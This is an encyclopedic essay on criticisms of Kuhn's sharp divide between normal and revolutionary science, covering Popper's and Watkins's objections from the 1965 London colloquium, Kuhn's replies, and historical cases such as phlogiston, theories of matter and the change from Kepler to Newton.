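# Criticisms of the sharp divide between normal and revolutionary science

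## Kuhn's two kinds of science and the four claims in dispute

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science who had trained as a physicist. His best-known thesis is that a mature science alternates between two kinds of work. For long periods, scientists do what he called normal science, solving problems within a framework that hardly any of them question. Occasionally the framework breaks down and another replaces it, a change he called a scientific revolution. Since the 1960s, philosophers and historians have argued over whether the line between the two is sharp, and over how sharply Kuhn himself meant to draw it.

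Kuhn (1962) proposed the thesis in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to challenge an older view that science grows by steadily adding facts and laws. He observed that historians who held this view were finding simple questions harder to answer as they did more research. For example, no one could say exactly when oxygen was discovered. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for a purer form of ordinary air. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct gas by about 1777, but he continued to hold beliefs about it that later chemists rejected.

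### The scheme of 1962

On Kuhn's account, a field matures when its members acquire a paradigm. He defined paradigms as scientific achievements novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave that group plenty of problems to solve. He also used the word more loosely, which critics soon complained about. Electricity was one of his examples. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters. Benjamin Franklin's theory, which explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, ended most of the quarrelling. Some time between 1740 and 1780, electrical researchers began to take the foundations of their field for granted, and increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the learned public.

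Normal science is the research that follows. Kuhn sorted it into three classes: measuring the facts that the paradigm makes important, bringing theory and observation into closer agreement, and working out the theory where it is still vague. For instance, Newton's *Principia* (1687) implied that one constant governs the gravitational attraction between any two masses, but Newton could solve his own problems without knowing its value. Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, and outstanding experimenters kept improving the figure long after. Kuhn called such work mopping up. He did not mean it as an insult, since he thought that only people who trusted their framework would study a small part of nature in such detail.

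The problems of normal science are puzzles in the same sense as crosswords. Everybody assumes that a solution exists, rules limit what may count as a solution, and failure reflects on the solver. Kuhn remarked that finding a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle, because there may be no solution. His astronomical example of a puzzle is the motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. For sixty years after Newton first calculated this motion, the predicted value was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation, but most kept calculating. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that Newton's law could stand.

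An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm has created. In November 1895 Wilhelm Roentgen interrupted a routine study of cathode rays because a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus was glowing when it should not have been. Seven weeks later he was ready to announce X-rays, which Lord Kelvin at first called a hoax. X-rays were consistent with accepted theory, but they shocked physicists because many European laboratories had the same equipment and must have been producing the rays without knowing it. Physicists now had to repeat work they had thought finished.

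Scientists eventually resolve most anomalies or set them aside. But an anomaly may bring on a crisis if it touches something fundamental or defeats the best people in a field for long enough. In a crisis, scientists lose confidence in their framework and the rules of research loosen. Chemists of the early 1770s, for example, explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. But many substances gained weight when roasted, and the new study of gases kept producing results that nobody could fit to the theory consistently. Kuhn says that by the time Lavoisier began his experiments on gases, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases. A crisis doesn't always end in revolution, because scientists sometimes solve the problem within the old framework or leave it for a later generation.

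When a crisis does end in revolution, an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one, "in whole or in part". Lavoisier's theory that burning bodies take up oxygen from the air became the basis of a new chemistry, though Priestley never accepted the theory. The phlogiston theory had explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do by supposing that every metal contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no explanation for this resemblance, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count that as a fault.

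Losses of this kind are part of what Kuhn meant by incommensurability. Two successive paradigms lack a common measure because their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them, and because they use the same words differently. Kuhn illustrated the difference in meaning with a derivation. When the laws of relativity are restricted to speeds that are small compared with that of light, (*v*/*c*)² ≪ 1, they yield equations of exactly the same form as Newton's. Kuhn denied that this makes Newton's theory a special case of Einstein's that cannot conflict with it. He argued that the symbol for mass in the new equations still stands for Einstein's mass, which is convertible with energy, whereas Newton's mass is always conserved. If the symbol is redefined to mean Newton's mass, the equations become Newton's, but then they have not been derived from Einstein's. He granted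 that the derivation explains why Newton's laws work so well at ordinary speeds, and that most of his contemporaries did not share his view that the two theories are incompatible.

### The London colloquium and the quarrel with Popper

On 13 July 1965 Kuhn opened a symposium at Bedford College in London. Karl Popper, who chaired it, held that a theory is scientific if tests could refute it, and that knowledge grows as scientists overthrow their theories and find better ones. The other main speakers were meant to be Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend. Kuhn had discussed a draft of his book with Feyerabend at Berkeley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Neither Lakatos nor Feyerabend produced a paper in time, so John Watkins of the London School of Economics stepped in at a few weeks' notice. Kuhn had expected to have until the day of the symposium to finish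 his own paper, but instead he sent it to Watkins across the Atlantic in instalments.

Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) published the results in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, and warned in their preface that the volume reconstructed and expanded the discussion rather than reporting it faithfully. Kuhn's opening paper appears there essentially as he read it. Watkins, Popper and Stephen Toulmin revised theirs slightly, and Margaret Masterman finished hers in 1966. The final versions of Lakatos's and Feyerabend's papers, and of Kuhn's reply to his critics, date only from 1969. The book is therefore a better guide to what the contributors thought after up to four more years of argument than to what they said that afternoon.

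Kuhn (1970), in the opening paper, *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?*, began by noting that he and Popper both denied that science grows by accretion and both looked to its actual history for evidence. They disagreed about testing. Kuhn distinguished between testing the accepted theory and testing a scientist's own conjecture about how to solve a particular problem, for example that something in the diet of laboratory rats is making them fat. Scientists test such conjectures constantly, but Kuhn argued that in normal research nobody tests the theory, because it defines the problem and supplies the assurance that the problem has a solution. If the conjecture fails, the failure counts against the scientist, so "it is the individual scientist rather than current theory which is tested".

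Popper's favourite cases were Lavoisier's experiments on roasting metals, the 1919 eclipse expedition that tested general relativity, and the 1950s experiments that overturned the conservation of parity, a supposed symmetry between left and right in physics. Kuhn accepted all three as real tests of theory, but he objected that such episodes are very rare and that Popper had described all of science in terms that fit only its occasional revolutions.

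Popper traced the growth of knowledge to the critical debates of the early Greek philosophers. Kuhn thought those debates looked like philosophy, and that astronomy and a few other fields had become sciences by the Hellenistic period precisely because their practitioners had stopped arguing that way. He said it is "the abandonment of critical discourse that marks the transition to a science". Argument over fundamentals returns only in a crisis, when scientists have to choose between rival theories.

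Kuhn used astrology as his test case because Popper often cited it as a pseudo-science whose practitioners escaped refutation by being vague. Kuhn answered that many recorded astrological predictions failed outright, and that astrologers admitted this. They also had respectable excuses, because few people knew the exact moment of their birth and the tables of planetary positions were poor. But they could do nothing about a failure. An astronomer whose prediction went wrong could re-examine old observations, make new ones, or adjust the system of circles he used to compute the planets' paths, and each of these was a puzzle for a skilled person. An astrologer faced too many possible sources of error, most of them beyond his control, to learn anything from any single failure. Kuhn concluded that astrology could not have become a science even if the stars did control human lives.

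Kuhn cautioned against looking for a "sharp or decisive" criterion of what counts as science. He was talking about the line between science and other pursuits, not the line between normal and extraordinary research, on which his case against Popper depends heavily. If scientists tested their basic theories a little every day, Popper would have been exaggerating something common, and Kuhn could not have accused him of mistaking the exception for the rule.

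### Four claims in one

Calling the divide between normal and revolutionary science sharp involves at least four claims: that the two sorts of change differ in kind, that they occur in separate periods, that a revolution changes everything together, and that people can tell at the time which sort is under way. Kuhn's book contains support for each claim, usually with a qualification nearby. Any one of the claims could be false even if the other three were true.

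Kuhn held that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind. Normal research, he wrote, is "a highly cumulative enterprise", while a revolution rebuilds a field from new fundamentals. But he also placed discoveries on a continuum from the shocking to the anticipated, and denied that any sharp line separates a puzzle from a counterinstance (a fact that tells against the theory). Copernicus saw counterinstances where most of Ptolemy's other successors had seen puzzles. A revolution might therefore be only a very large adjustment of the sort that normal research makes every week. It could still be distinct in the way a great earthquake is. Such an earthquake differs from a tremor only in magnitude, yet it may follow decades of quiet, move a whole district together and be obvious to everyone.

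Kuhn also claimed that the two kinds of science occur in separate periods, but a field could have both kinds without separate periods. He held that debates about fundamentals almost vanish in normal times and return just before and during revolutions, though he allowed that two paradigms can, rarely, coexist peacefully and that a new one often appears in early form before the crisis has gone far. In a hypothetical field, nine physicists out of ten might always solve puzzles while the tenth always works on a rival framework. The two activities have little in common, everyone knows who is doing which, and if the tenth physicist wins, the rival framework replaces the old one all at once.

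Some passages in Kuhn's book describe revolutions as wholesale changes, while others allow them to be partial. He wrote that the passage from one paradigm to another must happen "all at once (though not necessarily in an instant) or not at all". He reasoned that the two paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, so logic and neutral experience cannot force scientists to make the change one step at a time. He also held that scientists learn theory, methods and standards together, usually as an inseparable mixture, so a change of paradigm usually changes the standards as well. But his definition of a revolution includes the words "in part", and he said that X-rays were revolutionary for physicists who worked on radiation but only an addition to knowledge for astronomers. (He redefined revolution in later work.) If a field replaced its instruments in one decade and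 its theory in another, the change would not be wholesale, but each replacement could still be a real break with the past, with quiet years before and after it, and obvious to the people living through it.

Kuhn's evidence is thinnest for the remaining claim, that the two kinds of science can be told apart at the time. He listed symptoms of extraordinary research: competing versions of the theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy. Shortly before Werner Heisenberg's work opened the way to a new quantum theory, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he "had been a movie comedian". Kuhn conceded that such frank admissions are extremely rare. The symptoms are also those of a crisis, which may not lead to a revolution, and once a revolution is over, textbooks present its results as steady progress. Watkins,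 in Lakatos and Musgrave, argued that every theory has unsolved puzzles, so a theory in breakdown differs from a healthy one only in having too many. Since nobody knows how many is too many, he argued, historians can apply the criterion only after the event.

Even if Watkins is right, Kuhn's history could be correct in every other respect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory despite two persistent discrepancies, in the motion of the moon's perigee and in the orbit of Mercury. Better mathematics resolved the first in 1750, but resolving the second took a revolution, general relativity. While either discrepancy remained, astronomers had no way of knowing how it would be resolved.

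## Popper's objection that there are many gradations between normal and extraordinary scientists

*Normal Science and its Dangers*, Popper's eight-page reply to Kuhn in Lakatos and Musgrave, opens with concessions. Popper called Kuhn's criticism of him the most interesting he had so far come across, agreed that normal science exists, and admitted that he had been "only dimly aware" of the difference between it and extraordinary research. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, quotes a stronger private remark in which Popper described normal science as Kuhn's "main discovery" and said that he himself had certainly not seen it.

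Popper claimed to have come close to the idea of normal science in 1934. The preface to his first book says that a scientist can go straight to the heart of a problem because a structure of accepted doctrine already exists and supplies the problem. Kuhn had quoted disapprovingly from the sentences that originally followed this passage but had overlooked the passage itself. Popper took the oversight as support for his view that people approach everything, including books, with a theory already in mind.

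Popper denied that normal science is normal. He described the normal scientist as a not-too-critical professional who accepts the ruling dogma and takes up a new theory only when almost everyone else has. He claimed that few, if any, scientists recorded in history were like that, and that "there are many gradations" between Kuhn's normal and extraordinary scientists.

Historians tend to record people who changed something, which weakens any appeal to the scientists whom history records. Kuhn had already remarked that the exploits of a Copernicus or an Einstein make better reading than those of a Brahe or a Lorentz. Nye, in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views*, quotes him as writing that "almost none of the research undertaken by even the greatest scientist" aims at revolution. Since this claim is about research and Popper's is about people, both could be true if great scientists spend most of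 their working lives on puzzles and a small part on something else.

The historian L. Pearce Williams, another contributor to Lakatos and Musgrave, thought that neither Popper nor Kuhn had enough evidence. Michael Faraday's published papers look like puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that from 1821 he was testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force. Williams also cited spectroscopy between 1870 and 1900 as evidence against Popper, since researchers mapped the spectra of the elements ever more precisely and refuted very little. He said that nobody yet knew how many apparently normal scientists were revolutionaries at heart. If Faraday was typical, published papers are a poor guide to whether a scientist is doing normal or revolutionary science, and the scientist's colleagues seldom have much other evidence.

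Popper was uneasy about settling the matter with evidence of this sort. He ended his paper by asking whether Kuhn would consult the normal sociologist or the extraordinary one about what is normal in science. Kuhn replied that he was puzzled, since Popper's own writings are full of historical examples. Kuhn had a point, because Popper's statement that few recorded scientists were normal is a historical claim, which logic cannot establish.

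### Boltzmann, Darwin and the botanist

Ludwig Boltzmann was an Austrian physicist who explained heat through the statistics of moving molecules. According to Popper, he did not lead a major revolution, since he was to a considerable extent a follower of James Clerk Maxwell. But Popper also thought he was as far from a normal scientist as anybody could be, because he fought the ruling fashion of his day. Popper did not name the fashion, but he presumably meant the view, associated with the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, that atoms had no place in physics.

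It isn't clear that this makes Boltzmann an intermediate case, because whether his results replaced a framework is a separate question from whether he agreed with the people around him. Popper added that the fashion prevailed only on the Continent and had few adherents in England. This helps Kuhn, who allowed for rival schools within a science. Kuhn's example was the French electricians of the early nineteenth century, whose school included almost none of the British ones. Boltzmann might likewise have been a normal scientist in Maxwell's school who lived among members of another. Kuhn's reply does not discuss Boltzmann, so this defence is not his own, and it creates a problem for him. If Continental physicists disputed the existence of atoms while doing productive research, then a dispute over fundamentals and ordinary puzzle-solving went on in the same years. That would count against Kuhn's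 claim that the two kinds of science occupy separate periods.

Popper thought Charles Darwin was hardly a revolutionary before he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Even afterwards he was a "reluctant revolutionary", a phrase Popper borrowed from Williams's description of Max Planck. Yet *The Voyage of the Beagle*, Darwin's book about his travels, is full of new and fundamental problems and competing conjectures about how to solve them. Popper uses Darwin to argue that a scientist can have no wish to overthrow anything and still do much more than apply what he has learned.

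Kuhn never answered this case either, but one can build an answer from his reply. He classed the study of heredity and phylogeny (the lines of descent of living things) before the mid-nineteenth century as a proto-science, a field whose practitioners reach testable conclusions but have no theory good enough to support puzzle-solving. He expected people in such fields to criticise one another constantly and to keep starting afresh. A young naturalist with basic questions and several competing guesses is what one would expect to find there. So Darwin before 1859 would be neither a normal nor an extraordinary scientist, and he could hardly be a gradation between the two.

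Kuhn did say what a mature field needs, so this reply is less of a convenient way to dispose of an awkward example than it may look. The field's theory must yield concrete predictions, and for some interesting class of phenomena these must succeed consistently. The theory must also explain why the methods of prediction work as well as they do and suggest how to improve them, and improving them must be hard enough to challenge very able people. The study of descent before Darwin would have struggled to make consistently successful predictions, let alone meet the later conditions. Popper's further statement that Kuhn's scheme does not fit biology *since* Darwin and Pasteur would be more damaging, because biology becomes harder to dismiss as immature with every decade, but he made it in half a sentence and gave no examples.

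Popper's most interesting case is the descriptive botanist, because it concerns the work rather than the scientist's temperament. Popper could think of hardly any science less revolutionary than descriptive botany. But a botanist who records where plants grow will soon want to know why they grow there, and why some strains resist a disease that kills others. Answering these questions requires experiments, which lead to plant physiology and before long to theoretical science. Popper wrote that the stages "merge almost imperceptibly" and that genuine problems arise at each of them.

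The gradation here runs from description through experiment to theory, and Kuhn's normal science includes all three. The botanist could move from description to theory without anyone having to give up a belief.

Popper's case therefore rests on his insistence that the botanist faces genuine problems, not puzzles. He took "puzzle" to mean a routine exercise that is neither serious nor deep, though he allowed that Kuhn might be using it for what Popper called a problem. Kuhn used the word in a third sense, in which a puzzle may demand the highest talent but failure to solve it counts against the solver. To use the botanist against Kuhn, we would need to know whether the botanist blamed the experiment or the accepted physiology when an experiment on a resistant strain went wrong, and Popper did not say. His example does support the more modest conclusion that people who pass from one kind of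 work to another may not notice when they do so, which bears on whether anyone can tell at the time which kind of science is under way.

Gradations between scientists also need not imply gradations between kinds of science. People in a border town may have every degree of skill in French and German, but this does not show that French shades into German. Similarly, scientists might divide their time and loyalties in any proportion between solving puzzles and questioning frameworks, and the two activities could still differ in kind.

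### Theories of matter

Popper's historical argument is stronger. He conceded that Kuhn's pattern of long periods under one ruling theory fits astronomy fairly well, but denied that it fits the theory of matter. He said that at least three sorts of theory have competed since antiquity: those that treat matter as continuous, those that treat it as made of atoms, and those that combine the two. For a time there was also Mach's position, which treated matter as a metaphysical concept and denied that physics could have a theory of its structure. Its supporters wanted all physical theories to follow the phenomenological theory of heat, which relates measurable quantities such as temperature and pressure without describing what heat consists of. Popper maintained that discussion between supporters of the competing theories had been constant and fruitful. Watkins remembered him making the same argument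 in a seminar on Kuhn's book, and Feyerabend made a similar one about the physics of the later nineteenth century.

If Popper is right, scientists argued about fundamentals continuously for more than two thousand years with no breakdown in communication. The claim that normal and revolutionary science occur in separate periods would then be false for one of the oldest subjects in science.

Kuhn accepted Popper's history of theories of matter but denied that it mattered. In his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave, he argued that no community of specialists was responsible for such theories until the twentieth century, and that the phrase "theories of matter" did not even separate scientific from philosophical concerns. He called these theories "a tool for scientists rather than a subject matter". In his view, different specialties chose different tools and sometimes criticised one another's choices,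 but each practised normal science on its own subject.

His best evidence is chemistry in the first half of the nineteenth century. John Dalton's atomic theory had helped chemists develop the law of constant proportion, which states that a given compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight. It had also given them the law of multiple proportions and the notion of combining weights. Chemists used all of these every day, yet they could disagree widely about what atoms were, or whether atoms existed.

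This is a good defence of separate periods against Popper, but it weakens another part of the sharp divide, the claim that a revolution changes everything together. Later in the same reply, Kuhn listed atomism among the models that members of a scientific community may share, alongside their laws, values and standard examples of solved problems. If chemists could work without agreeing on atomism, scientists do not have to accept or reject a framework as a whole. One part can be in dispute, and presumably can change, while the others stay the same.

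Kuhn's answer may also be too easy to give, because whenever a critic finds a field without a consensus, a defender of Kuhn can divide it into smaller communities until each has one. Kuhn proposed to identify communities by their members' common education, their awareness of one another's work and how fully they communicate professionally, all of which historians can check without asking what the members believe. But he also included the relative unanimity of their professional judgement, and if agreement is part of what defines a community, then it is partly true by definition that communities agree. He acknowledged that very little information about community structure existed.

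Kindi defends Kuhn in *The Kuhnian Straw Man* by arguing that his scheme was a philosophical model, which he used to challenge an idealised image of science and never meant as an accurate depiction of historical facts. This is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's 1969 reply, in which he said that his remarks on scientific development were both descriptions and prescriptions. He also answered his critics' historical cases with historical arguments, and suggested that they look further for counterexamples.

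### The myth of the framework

Popper thought that the historical dispute rested on a logical one. As he read Kuhn, scientists can discuss something rationally only if they already agree on fundamentals, so they cannot rationally discuss the fundamentals. He called this the myth of the framework and regarded it as a kind of relativism. His essay *The Myth of the Framework* defines relativism as the doctrine that truth depends on our intellectual background and may vary from one framework to another.

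Popper admitted in his answer to Kuhn that at any moment we are prisoners of our theories, expectations, past experience and language, but only "in a Pickwickian sense", meaning not literally. He said that if we try, we can break out at any time into another framework that is better and roomier, and that we can break out of that one too.

Popper's evidence was that people do communicate across very different frameworks. English and Hopi are totally different languages, yet many Hopi speakers have mastered English. In physics he pointed to the theories of gravity of Newton and Einstein, which have several points of contact. One of these is Poisson's equation,

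∇²φ = 4πGρ,

which relates the Newtonian gravitational potential φ to the density of matter ρ, with *G* as the gravitational constant. Einstein's equations reduce to it when gravity is weak and matter moves slowly. Popper concluded that the two theories are rationally comparable, and that by Einstein's theory Newton's is an excellent approximation except for bodies on markedly elongated orbits.

Popper agreed with Kuhn that scientists need a framework to do research at all, but held that they can leave it whenever they like. Kuhn objected that it is "very nearly a contradiction in terms" for something to be both essential and freely dispensable.

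This argument of Kuhn's is invalid. Popper had said explicitly that whoever breaks out of one framework ends up in another, so on his view scientists always need some framework but can give up any particular one. Kuhn makes a better argument a few lines later, where he says that scientists must live with a framework and explore it before they can break it. Even if scientists can change frameworks at any time, changing them constantly would leave little time for research.

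The disagreement is then about how hard it is to change frameworks. If it is always very hard, a community will change frameworks rarely and all its members will notice, as the claim of separate periods requires. But the difficulty varies widely, and if some changes are easy, one would expect them to happen often.

Kuhn also thought the colloquium itself was evidence against Popper's view. If people could step out of their frameworks at will, Kuhn's critics should have had no special trouble stepping into his, but he believed their essays showed that they had a great deal. This evidence is not very strong, since a critic may understand a position and still think it wrong.

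Kuhn took the comparison with languages more seriously. He said that nobody had ever believed languages were untranslatable, but that learning a second language is different from translating between two, and translation always involves compromises. For example, chemists counted alloys as compounds before Dalton and as mixtures after him. Each group used the word "compound" without difficulty, but the same sentence could be about different substances for each. Kuhn therefore denied that scientists have a neutral language in which to compare the consequences of two theories point by point. He did not deny that they can discuss the theories, or that accuracy, scope and simplicity are good reasons for preferring one to the other.

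By 1969, therefore, Kuhn was not defending the myth in the form Popper attacked. Even if Popper were completely right on this point, most of the sharp divide would remain. The change from Newton's theory to Einstein's could have been rare, sweeping and unlike anything in ordinary research even if physicists had excellent reasons for it. The threat to Kuhn's scheme comes from Popper's words "at any time", but his examples do little to support them, since physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory to Einstein's.

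### Whether normal science is a danger

Popper also disliked normal science, regardless of how common it was. He pitied the normal scientist as the victim of a dogmatic education who had learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it. He recalled that in about 1933 his friend Philipp Frank had complained that the engineering students he taught wanted only to "know the facts" and were uneasy with theories that were not generally accepted. Popper saw this attitude as a danger to science and even to civilisation.

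At one point Popper used his dislike of normal science as evidence against Kuhn. He reasoned that if Kuhn was right, many great scientists must have been normal scientists. But Popper did not feel sorry for them, so he concluded that Kuhn could not be quite right. This argument works only if everyone who solves puzzles deserves pity, which Kuhn disputed.

Popper's ethical complaint does not bear on any of the four claims. If anything, he had to assume that normal science differs noticeably from critical science, since otherwise he would have had nothing to warn against. He called the normal scientist's attitude dangerous even though he thought it rare, because he feared it might become the norm.

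Kuhn answered that explaining why an enterprise works doesn't mean approving of it. But he also thought that scientists should behave more or less as they do. He recommended Popper's policy of constant criticism for philosophy and the proto-sciences, but recommended that mature sciences hold back from it until something goes wrong. He observed that people in philosophy and the arts continually struggle to break with tradition and don't produce the kind of progress that physicists do. This is a weak argument for restraint, because Kuhn himself held that such fields lack something that no rule of method can supply, so their record doesn't show what constant criticism would do to physics.

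Schindler argues that Popper misdescribed normal science. He says that scientists stay with a framework because it has solved problems that its rivals could not, and that they have no good reason to attack it while there is no better alternative. He points out that Kuhn's 1962 book never calls normal scientists dogmatic, and that Kuhn agreed to come to London only if the word "dogma" was removed from the title of his session. Schindler knows of only one place where Kuhn described normal science as uncritical, the remark about abandoning critical discourse, and he attributes it to a desire for contrast with Popper. He may be right, but the remark was a central statement of the paper that Popper was answering. Schindler also concedes that Kuhn described the education of scientists as dogmatic. Bad teaching was Popper's main complaint, but Schindler replies that scientists can outgrow their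 education.

Popper and Kuhn were closer on dogmatism than their language suggests. Popper wrote in the same paper that he had always stressed the need for some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never discover how powerful their theories are. "Always" was an exaggeration, since Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, found only two other such statements in everything Popper had published before 1970. The philosopher Parusniková objects that Popper had no objective criterion for how much dogmatism is proper. Kuhn was no more precise about when scientists should stop restraining their criticism, and Rowbottom complains that he never made clear how severe a trouble spot must be. Kuhn said that he and Popper differed only over nuances on these questions.

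Rowbottom proposes to resolve the dispute between Popper and Kuhn through a division of labour. He argues that both asked how a single scientist ought to behave and then extended the answer to everyone, whereas a group can contain some people who solve puzzles and others who attack the theory. This is a little unfair to Kuhn, who wrote that scientists should differ in how much anomaly they tolerate so that the group can spread its risk. But Kuhn expected the critics to appear mainly when puzzle-solving ran into trouble. If some of them are always at work, as Rowbottom's proposal allows, the foundations of a science could be questioned continuously, though by fewer critics or with less success in some years than in others.

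## Watkins's argument that normal science could not produce a revolution

Rowbottom's proposal allows a science to have critics of its foundations at all times. Watkins (1970), in *Against 'Normal Science'*, argued that a science must have such critics long before a revolution, or the revolution could never begin. He asked how the first person to hold a new paradigm could have arrived at it, leaving aside how it spreads once a few people have accepted it. He concluded that a new paradigm "never could emerge from Normal Science as characterized by Kuhn".

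Watkins also compared Kuhn's normal scientist to a biblical scholar reconciling two passages that seem to contradict each other, and suspected Kuhn of seeing science as the scientist's religion. Kuhn replied that it would do no harm if his description fitted theology too, since he was discussing only fields that try to explain natural phenomena in detail.

### From three premises to an instant paradigm

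Watkins attributed five theses to Kuhn and gave each a name:

1. Paradigm-Monopoly: a scientist under the sway of one paradigm cannot seriously entertain a rival.
2. No-Interregnum: a scientist gives up one paradigm only to take up another, with little or no time in between.
3. Incompatibility: the new paradigm contradicts the old one.
4. Gestalt-Switch: a scientist changes paradigms quickly and decisively, much as someone looking at an ambiguous drawing of a bird suddenly sees an antelope.
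5. Instant-Paradigm: the first scientist to adopt a new paradigm invents it at the moment he adopts it.

The premises Paradigm-Monopoly, No-Interregnum and Incompatibility together imply that a scientist always has exactly one paradigm, and that he cannot move gradually from the old one to the new by adding to his beliefs, because the two contradict each other. He has to switch all at once, which is the Gestalt-Switch thesis. The inventor of the new paradigm therefore could not have worked on it beforehand, because he could not take it seriously while he still held the old one. He must have invented and adopted it at the same time. Watkins compared this to making instant coffee, which takes more than an instant but, unlike making a steak-and-kidney pie, does not happen in stages.

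Watkins found this barely credible as psychology. The new paradigm would have to be large and definite enough from the start to turn its inventor against a theory that had dominated his thinking, and Watkins doubted that even a genius could think up such a paradigm in the middle of the night. If the Instant-Paradigm thesis is false, at least one of its premises is false too. Watkins kept Incompatibility, because Popper also wanted new theories to contradict old ones, so that experiments could decide between them. He therefore had to reject Paradigm-Monopoly, No-Interregnum or both, and he thought the two were connected. He argued that developing a rival to an established theory takes years, so someone must have been thinking heretically for a long time before any paradigm changed.

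Watkins kept the Incompatibility thesis only after separating it from incommensurability. He thought Kuhn was incoherent in asserting both, since people who call Genesis and geology incommensurable usually mean that the two do not conflict. Kuhn answered that he had borrowed the word from mathematics, where it does not mean "incomparable". The side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, but the diagonal is visibly longer.

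Kuhn did say most of what Watkins attributed to him. He wrote in 1962 that the new paradigm "emerges all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night", and in his opening paper he described theories as "invented in one piece". In the latter passage, however, he was denying that scientists build up theories by induction from facts, and he expected Popper to agree. In the 1962 sentence he also allowed that what emerges may be only a hint, sufficient for later development. Watkins quoted this qualification but thought that a hint could not convert anybody. Kuhn disagreed, holding that the early versions of most new paradigms are crude and that their first supporters take them up on faith, often for aesthetic reasons. In his view, Copernicus's astronomy and Louis de Broglie's theory of matter waves at first had little beyond aesthetic appeal to recommend them.

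The derivation of the Gestalt-Switch thesis also has a gap. A scientist could pass through a series of frameworks, each contradicting the one before on a single small point. He would always hold exactly one framework, yet he might need twenty years to get from the first to the last, and those two could be thoroughly incompatible. To rule this out, Watkins needed the further premise that there are no frameworks in between. Kuhn could hardly object to that premise, since he held that a scientist must change paradigms all at once or not at all. But anyone who rejects Kuhn's claim can accept Watkins's other three premises and still believe that science changes gradually.

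### The ancestry of the inverse square law

Watkins's historical evidence against instant paradigms is the law of gravitation, which states that two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

Under the inverse square law of gravity, the force between two bodies falls to a quarter if the distance between them doubles. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, traced the law back from Newton to Robert Hooke, then to Kepler and Copernicus, and finally to Aristotle, who taught that heavy things naturally move towards the earth's centre. Duhem asked whether one man's mind was powerful enough to create a physical theory all in one piece, and answered "Surely no".

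This example shows that Newton did not invent every part of his theory. It does not show that anybody before him had been toying with the whole. Aristotle's falling bodies belonged to a universe with the earth at its centre, and someone can inherit all the parts of a theory and still put them together suddenly. Kuhn told similar stories himself. He traced Galileo's view of the pendulum to the fourteenth-century theory of impetus, which explained a thrown body's continued motion by a power that the thrower had put into it, and he still thought that something very like a gestalt switch had brought pendulums into existence. (Historians disagree about how much early modern science owed to medieval work in general.)

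Kuhn's own book contains better evidence of heresy. He wrote that the solutions to his three main examples of crisis had each been at least partly anticipated when the science concerned was not in crisis. Aristarchus put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, before there was a Ptolemaic astronomy to rebel against. Jean Rey, Hooke and John Mayow proposed in the seventeenth century that burning bodies absorb something from the air, when chemistry was still what Kuhn called a proto-science. The critics of Newton's absolute space are the most useful case for Watkins, because scientists neglected them through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when Newtonian mechanics was as secure as any paradigm has ever been. Kuhn mentioned these people to show that nobody listens to an alternative until there is a crisis. He may be right, but his examples also show that alternatives existed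 before the crisis.

### Kepler's laws and the missing crisis

Watkins also tried to find a revolution with no crisis before it. Before Newton, he said, the dominant theory of the solar system was Kepler's. Textbooks often present Newton as having explained Kepler's laws, but strictly speaking he contradicted them. According to Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the sun, *a*, divided by the square of its period, *T*, is the same for every planet. In Newton's theory,

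*a*³/*T*² = *G*(*M* + *m*)/4π²,

where *M* is the mass of the sun and *m* that of the planet. The ratio is therefore slightly different for each planet, although even for Jupiter the planet's mass alters it by only about one part in a thousand. Newton's planets also attract one another, so none of them moves in the exact ellipse that Kepler's first law requires.

Watkins knew of one unsolved puzzle about Kepler's laws before Newton. Jupiter disturbed Saturn's orbit each time the two planets came into conjunction, and Newton remarked that this puzzled astronomers. But Kuhn held that every theory has unsolved puzzles, so this one could hardly amount to a breakdown. Newton did not seem to think that Kepler had failed. He stated Kepler's first two laws without correction in the same proposition to which he attached the remark about Saturn, and Edmond Halley's review of the *Principia* said that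 Newton had demonstrated the truth of Kepler's hypothesis. Edward (2024), in *Summary of some criticisms (from others) of Thomas Kuhn on science*, calls the change from Kepler to Newton a "low puzzle-pressure revolution". Watkins inferred that scientists sometimes replace a successful theory because someone has freely worked out a rival, and that the rival may then cause the crisis.

Kuhn replied that Watkins had looked for the crisis in the wrong field. The change from Kepler's orbits to Newton's might not have been a revolution for astronomers, though he admitted he lacked the evidence to be certain. Most of them already explained the shape of the orbits by some mechanism, and a small adjustment to it would account for departures from the ellipse. Newton corrected the orbits as a by-product of his work in mechanics, a subject that mathematical astronomers mentioned in their prefaces and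 then largely ignored. Mechanics did undergo a revolution, and Kuhn said it had been in a widely recognised crisis since the acceptance of Copernicanism, which had destroyed the old explanation of how things move on earth without supplying another.

Kuhn's 1969 Postscript to his book made this reply easier to defend. Kuhn now said that a crisis was only the usual prelude to a revolution, and that one community's work could cause a crisis in another. Edward lists a similar point among the criticisms of Kuhn, although Kuhn had already conceded it. It comes from a 1977 paper in which Maurice Mandelbaum argued that scientists may change their framework because of what they see happening in neighbouring fields.

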